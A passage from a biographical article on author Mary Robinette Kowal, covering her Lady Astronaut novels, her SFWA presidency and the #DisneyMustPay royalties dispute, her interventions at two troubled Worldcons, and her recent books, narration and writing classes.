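### A day at the pool

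While she was writing *The Calculating Stars*, Kowal became friends with several astronauts, who arranged for her to visit NASA. She most enjoyed the Neutral Buoyancy Laboratory in Houston, a huge pool where astronauts in spacesuits practice spacewalks. The water holds them up, so they can move around a full-size model of a space station much as they would in orbit.

Kowal spent a day there with the astronaut Kjell Lindgren during a development run, a dress rehearsal for a spacewalk. She sat in on the meetings before and after the dive and watched the support divers at work. She used her notes in several pieces of fiction. In "Articulated Restraint" (2019), a short story in the series, an astronaut has to rehearse a rescue in such a pool with a sprained ankle.

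Kowal, who also narrates audiobooks, told Locus that getting the rhythm of how people talk is often harder than getting the jargon right. In the novelette, Elma says that her voice becomes more even as things get worse, as if she were reporting to Mission Control. She uses that voice to tell the director how long her husband has to live.

### The later novels

*The Fated Sky* came out in August 2018, a month after the first book, although the Encyclopedia dates it to 2019. Elma narrates again. In the early 1960s the coalition wants to use her fame to keep public support for the first Mars expedition, so it gives her the place of Helen Carmouche, a colleague who has trained for the mission. Some of the crew resent her for it, and the program's racism continues on the long flight. *The Verge* reviewed the two 2018 novels together under a headline calling them "an enthralling alternate history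 of the space race". *The Fated Sky* was not a finalist for the Hugo or the Nebula.

Kowal changed narrators for *The Relentless Moon* (2020), which takes place while Elma is away. The new narrator, Nicole Wargin, is an astronaut and the wife of the governor of Kansas, and she knows how to get information out of people at parties. She goes to the Moon colony to find out who is sabotaging it, so the book is a spy novel as well as science fiction. Kowal had shifted genre in a similar way in the Glamourist Histories. *Publishers Weekly* gave *The Relentless Moon* a starred review and called it "hard science fiction at its most emotional, intimate, and insightful". The book was a finalist for the 2021 Hugo for best novel, and File 770 listed the whole series among that year's finalists for best series, but neither won.

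*The Martian Contingency* (2025) returns to Elma, who is on Mars from 1969 to 1971 to help build a settlement. She finds signs that something went badly wrong during the first expedition and that the people who were there have kept it out of the record. The publisher originally announced the book for 2022. Kowal wrote *The Spare Man* first because she thought a Mars colony would need more research, then found she had already done much of it for the earlier novels.

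According to the Encyclopedia, Elma is tired of high office and of having to keep proving that a woman is relevant, but she perseveres. The novel won the 2025 Dragon Award for alternate history, which the Dragon Con convention in Atlanta decides by a free public vote. Kowal said in 2023 that the novel was the last Lady Astronaut book she had under contract. *The Martian Contingency* (Kresal, 2026), a review for the alternate history publisher Sea Lion Press, places the series among books about how humanity might already be living on several planets.

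She has also published short stories about other characters in this world. "We Interrupt This Broadcast" (2013) is a prequel. "Amara's Giraffe", "Rockets Red" and "The Phobos Experience" appeared in 2018, the same year as the first two novels, and "In the Moon's House" followed in 2024.

Kowal raised money on Kickstarter for a collection, *Silent Spaces*, which she planned to publish in July 2025. It is unclear whether it came out on time. The Encyclopedia's list of her books, updated that October, omits it, but the list also omits *Molly on the Moon*, a picture book she published in 2022.

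## SFWA office, Worldcon and her work up to 2026

Kowal joined SFWA's board as secretary in 2008, the year she won the Campbell Award. She was vice president from 2010 to 2012. The members elected her president in 2019, and her term ended in 2021. Some event biographies from 2026 still list her as president, but they are out of date.

### The Nebula conference

SFWA presents the Nebula Awards at an annual gathering that began as an awards weekend and is now a conference for professional writers. Fancyclopedia, a fan-written encyclopedia of science fiction fandom, gives Kowal much of the credit for redesigning it, starting when she was secretary and continuing through her presidency. When Covid-19 spread in 2020, she decided early to move that year's conference online.

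According to Fancyclopedia, which gives no figures, the 2020 conference had its greatest reach yet. This is plausible, since nobody had to pay for a flight or a hotel. SFWA also announced the next year's finalists in a live stream. According to SFWA's events page, Kowal was to present it with the toastmaster, Aydrea Walden, and six members of SAG-AFTRA, the performers' union Kowal belongs to as a narrator.

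### Alan Dean Foster's royalties

The best-known dispute of Kowal's presidency, between Disney and the novelist Alan Dean Foster, began in SFWA's Grievance Committee, which tries to settle contract disputes between writers and publishers. If it succeeds, both sides stay anonymous. In *#DisneyMustPay Alan Dean Foster* (2020), Kowal wrote that as president she never heard from the committee when it was working. The president steps in when talks break down, as they did in this case.

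Foster said Disney owed him royalties on five books, all still in print. Disney acquired the rights to two of them when it bought Lucasfilm in 2012. One was the novelization of the first *Star Wars* film, which Foster wrote under George Lucas's name. The other was *Splinter of the Mind's Eye*, a sequel that could have become a second film if the first had done poorly. Foster had received royalties on both until Disney stopped paying.

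The other three were his novelizations of *Alien*, *Aliens* and *Alien 3*, which Disney acquired when it bought 20th Century Fox in 2019. He said Disney had never paid him for these or sent royalty statements. Without statements, a writer cannot easily tell how many copies have sold or how much to ask for.

On November 18, 2020, SFWA held a press conference and published a letter from Foster to Mickey Mouse. Foster wrote that he had advanced cancer and wanted the money Disney owed him, not charity. Kowal said that in her ten years with SFWA, it had never had to take a grievance public in this way.

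According to SFWA, Disney argued that it had bought the rights in Foster's contracts but not the obligations. Kowal objected that any publisher could then get out of a contract by selling it to a sister company. For example, a publisher that owes an author 5 percent on a book that brings in $100,000 a year could sell the contract to a company with the same owner, which would go on selling the book and keep the author's $5,000. The new company would say it never promised the author anything, while the previous publisher would no longer have any sales to pay royalties on.

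The Independent's *#DisneyMustPay* stated flatly that under US contract law Disney would have acquired the obligations along with the rights, though a company can sometimes buy rights under a contract without taking on the seller's debts. Even then, the seller still owes the money unless the writer agrees to release it, and Disney had bought whole companies, so whichever company owed Foster was probably part of Disney by then. At best, the argument that Disney had bought only the rights changed which company should pay.

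Above the Law's *Disney (Disney!) Accused Of Trying To Lawyer Its Way Out Of Paying* (2020) agreed with SFWA about the danger of sham sales, but warned that only one side had spoken and that the contracts might contain something strange. Kowal said that letting Disney's position stand could set a precedent and change how copyright and contracts work in the United States. This argument was less convincing, because a company's refusal to pay binds nobody else unless a court upholds it. Other publishers might still have copied Disney if the refusal had worked.

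Kowal gave Disney three ways to settle, all of which included paying the back royalties in full. Disney could keep publishing the books and pay Foster from then on, suspend publication until he had new contracts, or stop publishing them permanently. She asked for a meeting between Disney, SFWA and Foster's agent, Vaughne Lee Hansen.

Disney replied within days. In an update to Gizmodo's *Star Wars Legend Alan Dean Foster Says Disney Is Withholding Book Royalties*, a representative said the company would meet Foster after Thanksgiving, had been trying to arrange a meeting for over a year, and had received no answer to its last message, from March 2020. Kowal blamed Disney for the delay. She told TooFab (2020) that it had sent SFWA through three representatives, who took months to reply and started over each time.

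Foster and Disney also disagreed about whether Disney had asked for a non-disclosure agreement before it would talk. Foster said it had, and that in his fifty-year career nobody else had asked him for one before talks began. Disney told Gizmodo that it had only requested confidentiality by email. But TooFab reported that Disney had defended the agreement as standard for such discussions, which makes Foster's account easier to believe. Accepting either arrangement would have made it hard for him to go public.

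Disney also said that it had known only about the *Alien* books. SFWA says in a later history of the campaign that Disney learned about the missing *Star Wars* royalties during the *Alien* talks but would do nothing until Foster made a formal claim. Both accounts could be true if Disney meant that it had received a formal claim only for the *Alien* books.

Foster and Disney had resolved the matter by April 2021. SFWA's history does not give the amount he received, and no court ruled on whether Disney could take the rights without the obligations.

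Locus' *SFWA Launches #DisneyMustPay Joint Task Force* (2021) reported that about a dozen other authors had come to SFWA by then. The task force brought SFWA together with the Authors Guild and five other writers' groups, and more joined later, including both branches of the Writers Guild of America. Its individual members included Kowal, Neil Gaiman, Tess Gerritsen and Chuck Wendig. The task force asked supporters not to boycott Disney, because a boycott would hurt the writers who were getting paid.

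The task force wanted Disney to honor the contracts, pay what it owed, name a contact and provide a page explaining how to claim missing royalties. Kowal complained to Publishers Weekly that Disney was leaving it to authors to prove their claims while trying to cut them off from their professional organizations. Disney answered that it "continues to work directly with agents and authors". That hardly contradicts her, since she was objecting to Disney dealing with each author separately. Someone who wrote a tie-in comic years ago may not know that it is back in print.

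SFWA soon encountered a case close to Kowal's hypothetical sale. Fox had licensed the *Buffy the Vampire Slayer* comics to the publisher Dark Horse. After Disney bought Fox, it withdrew the license and gave it to Boom!, a publisher that Disney partly owns. When a *Buffy* author asked Boom! about missing royalties, Boom! replied that "royalties don't transfer". Unlike in Kowal's hypothetical, no company had sold a contract to a sister company, but the author was no better off.

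In September 2021, Writer Beware's *#DisneyMustPay Update* (2021) reported that other writers were still waiting. Donald F. Glut and James Kahn, who wrote the novelizations of the next two *Star Wars* films, also eventually settled their claims. Kowal welcomed the payments but said that Disney was treating less prominent writers differently. More than a year after the campaign began, she and the rest of the task force signed an open letter saying that Disney still refused to recognize what it owed to lesser-known authors. They were still asking for the contact and the page of instructions. SFWA says it is no longer actively running the campaign but will still help writers with claims.

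### Two Worldcons in trouble

Kowal has twice stepped in at a Worldcon in difficulty, first in San Jose in August 2018. A few weeks before that convention opened, the writer Bogi Takács, a Hugo finalist, found that the convention had rewritten Takács's biography with masculine pronouns, which Takács does not use. Gizmodo's *Worldcon Is Redoing Its Entire Program After Widespread Backlash* (2018) describes many of the other complaints that followed.

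Newer writers, some of them Hugo finalists, said the organizers had left them off panels because they were not well known enough. Nibedita Sen said the convention had turned down her panel on #OwnVoices because too few people had heard of the movement, which promoted books about marginalized people by authors from the same groups. Several established writers gave up their places to make room for newcomers. The chair, Kevin Roche, took down the draft program, apologized and promised to start again.

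Kowal offered to bring in a small team, and the committee accepted. John Picacio, the convention's artist guest of honor, volunteered the next morning, according to Amazing Stories' *WORLDCON76 PROGRAMMING ISSUES BEING ADDRESSED*. Sen, who had been turned away from the program, also joined. Kowal eventually named sixteen members and said that others preferred not to be named publicly.

*MRK's WorldCon 2018 Programming update* describes the first 48 hours of work, when Kowal and her team sorted every panel into those to keep, repair or replace. They chose to repair a panel if its idea was sound but its title, description or choice of speakers needed work. Most of the effort went into these repairs, so the result was less of a fresh start than Roche had promised. Kowal also praised much of the original programmers' work, without excusing their mistakes.

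Her team then offered the Hugo finalists and guests of honor first choice of panels. Several emails bounced, so Kowal posted her address and asked finalists to pass the message on to anyone they had been nominated with. She gave herself until the following Wednesday to rebalance the panels. One reader with convention programming experience warned her that the hardest job, scheduling, was still to come.

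Black Nerd Problems, which had criticized the first version of the program, said the new one met with "general satisfaction". Bleeding Cool (2018) reported that Takács and Rose Lemberg, who had both said they would not attend, had decided to come.

The 2016 Worldcon in Kansas City had revoked Kowal's own membership after she served alcohol during a panel, against the convention's rules. Fancyclopedia suggests that she may be the only Worldcon chair to have had a membership revoked.

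In July 2021, Kowal became chair of DisCon III, that year's Worldcon in Washington, five months before it opened. Both of its original chairs had resigned. One of them, Colette Fozard, wrote in *Fozard Guest Post About Resigning as Worldcon Co-Chair* that she left because of abuse of volunteers. DisCon III had announced and then retracted a plan to credit every contributor to a Hugo finalist while setting limits elsewhere. A commenter on File 770's *DisCon III Chair Lawhorn Resigns* connected the resignation of the other chair, Bill Lawhorn, with a withdrawn limit on how many people from each team could attend the Hugo ceremony, but another commenter asked how anyone knew that.

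Kowal chaired the convention while she was a finalist for two of its Hugos, and she stayed on the ballot. The Hugo rules exclude members of the organizing committee unless the committee has given full control of the awards to a subcommittee whose decisions it cannot overturn. In her statement on the convention's sponsorship, the main controversy of her time as chair, Kowal does not discuss her position as a finalist.

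The sponsor was Raytheon Intelligence and Space, part of one of the largest American arms manufacturers. It paid for the red carpet at the Hugo ceremony, where guests could be photographed. Gizmodo reported that the news spread after fans noticed the sponsorship. Women Write About Comics' *2021 Hugo Awards Celebrate Imagination, Wonder, and an Arms Manufacturer* pointed out that another Raytheon division makes the Paveway laser-guided bomb, which American forces used heavily in Iraq and Afghanistan. The novelist Catherynne Valente wrote that she could not imagine who had approved the sponsorship.

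Kowal apologized five days after the ceremony. Locus' *Discon III Sponsorship Apology* (2021) printed her statement, in which she took full responsibility for accepting the money and said the finalists had not known about it. She said DisCon III would donate the same amount to an organization dedicated to peace and that she would also contribute personally. She also apologized for the delay in responding, which she blamed on travel after the convention.

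She chose not to explain how the decision came about, because anything she said would sound like an excuse, but her advice to future organizers hints at it. She told them to write a sponsorship policy, research potential sponsors and adopt a statement of values to guide decisions, and admitted that DisCon III had done none of this.

The Mary Sue's *DisCon III Apologizes for Military Contractor Raytheon Sponsorship of 2021 Convention* called the apology appropriate and well written, but found the lack of explanation frustrating and noted that nobody had said how much Raytheon paid. The convention withheld the name of the peace organization to protect it from harassment, so outsiders cannot check the donation either. The Mary Sue doubted that the advice would prevent a repeat, because a different group runs Worldcon each year and has no structured way to learn from the previous one. San Jose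 had the same weakness, and the repairs there also depended on whoever volunteered.

### Books, audiobooks and classes since 2022

*The Spare Man* (2022) is a murder mystery on a cruise ship bound for Mars. Kowal modeled it on the *Thin Man* films, so it has a rich wife, a husband who is a retired detective, a small dog and many cocktails. It was a finalist for the 2023 Hugo Award for Best Novel.

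Two years later she published her translation of *The Night Guest*, a short horror novel by the Icelandic writer Hildur Knútsdóttir. Its heroine wakes exhausted every morning and learns from a step-counting watch that she has been walking for miles in her sleep.

"Marginalia" (2024), a story in *Uncanny Magazine*, takes its giant snails from drawings of knights fighting snails in the margins of medieval manuscripts. It was a finalist for the 2025 Hugo for best short story. Kowal published *Apprehension* and *The Martian Contingency* in 2025.

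Kowal's schedule for the 2026 Worldcon, which she posted as *MRK at LAcon V (World Con)*, included panels on puppetry, collaborative writing, science fiction murder mysteries and audiobook production, along with a live recording of *Writing Excuses*. She was also due to give a talk about her cat, Elsie, who presses buttons that play recorded words. Kowal credits Elsie with a vocabulary of 130 words and with inventing the phrase "laser bird". A cat can learn that pressing a button brings a result, but it is much harder to establish whether she intends two words as a phrase.

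Kowal still narrates other people's books. In the September 2026 issue of her newsletter, *The Mary Robinette Gazette*, she promoted fundraising campaigns for two audiobooks she hoped to record: *Undeniable*, a supernatural thriller by Jes Honard and Marie Parks, and *The Sapphics Strike Back*, an anthology about lesbians in space. She had narrated the first book in each series. Searches turned up no statement by Kowal on generative AI, its training on books or synthetic audiobook narration, though they did not cover her social media posts, interviews or signatures on open letters.

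Kowal now spends much of her time teaching. Her Write Your Novel workshop meets every Monday for two hours of instruction and writing. On Sundays she runs Make Me Write, in which participants write for 90 minutes and then watch Kowal or a guest work for half an hour. Write Your Novel was to start a unit on endings on September 1, according to the August issue. Kowal had trouble with endings in her own first novels. She recommends the unit even to people who have just started a book, because it helps them think about where the story is going, though she doesn't promise that anyone will finish.

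From September 3 to 11, 2026, Kowal taught on the *Writing Excuses* cruise from Seattle to Alaska, which she called the last "for now". Many of the students wanted to talk about perfectionism. She told her newsletter readers that writers can get worse for a while after learning something new, because they haven't yet absorbed it. As a puppetry intern, she had a similar experience each time her mentor made her switch hands.

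*Writing Excuses* plans to hold its next retreat on land, in Indianapolis, from June 10 to 16, 2027. The podcast is organizing it with the novelist Maurice Broaddus and the Ray Bradbury Center, and Kowal will teach alongside Broaddus and Jason Aukerman.
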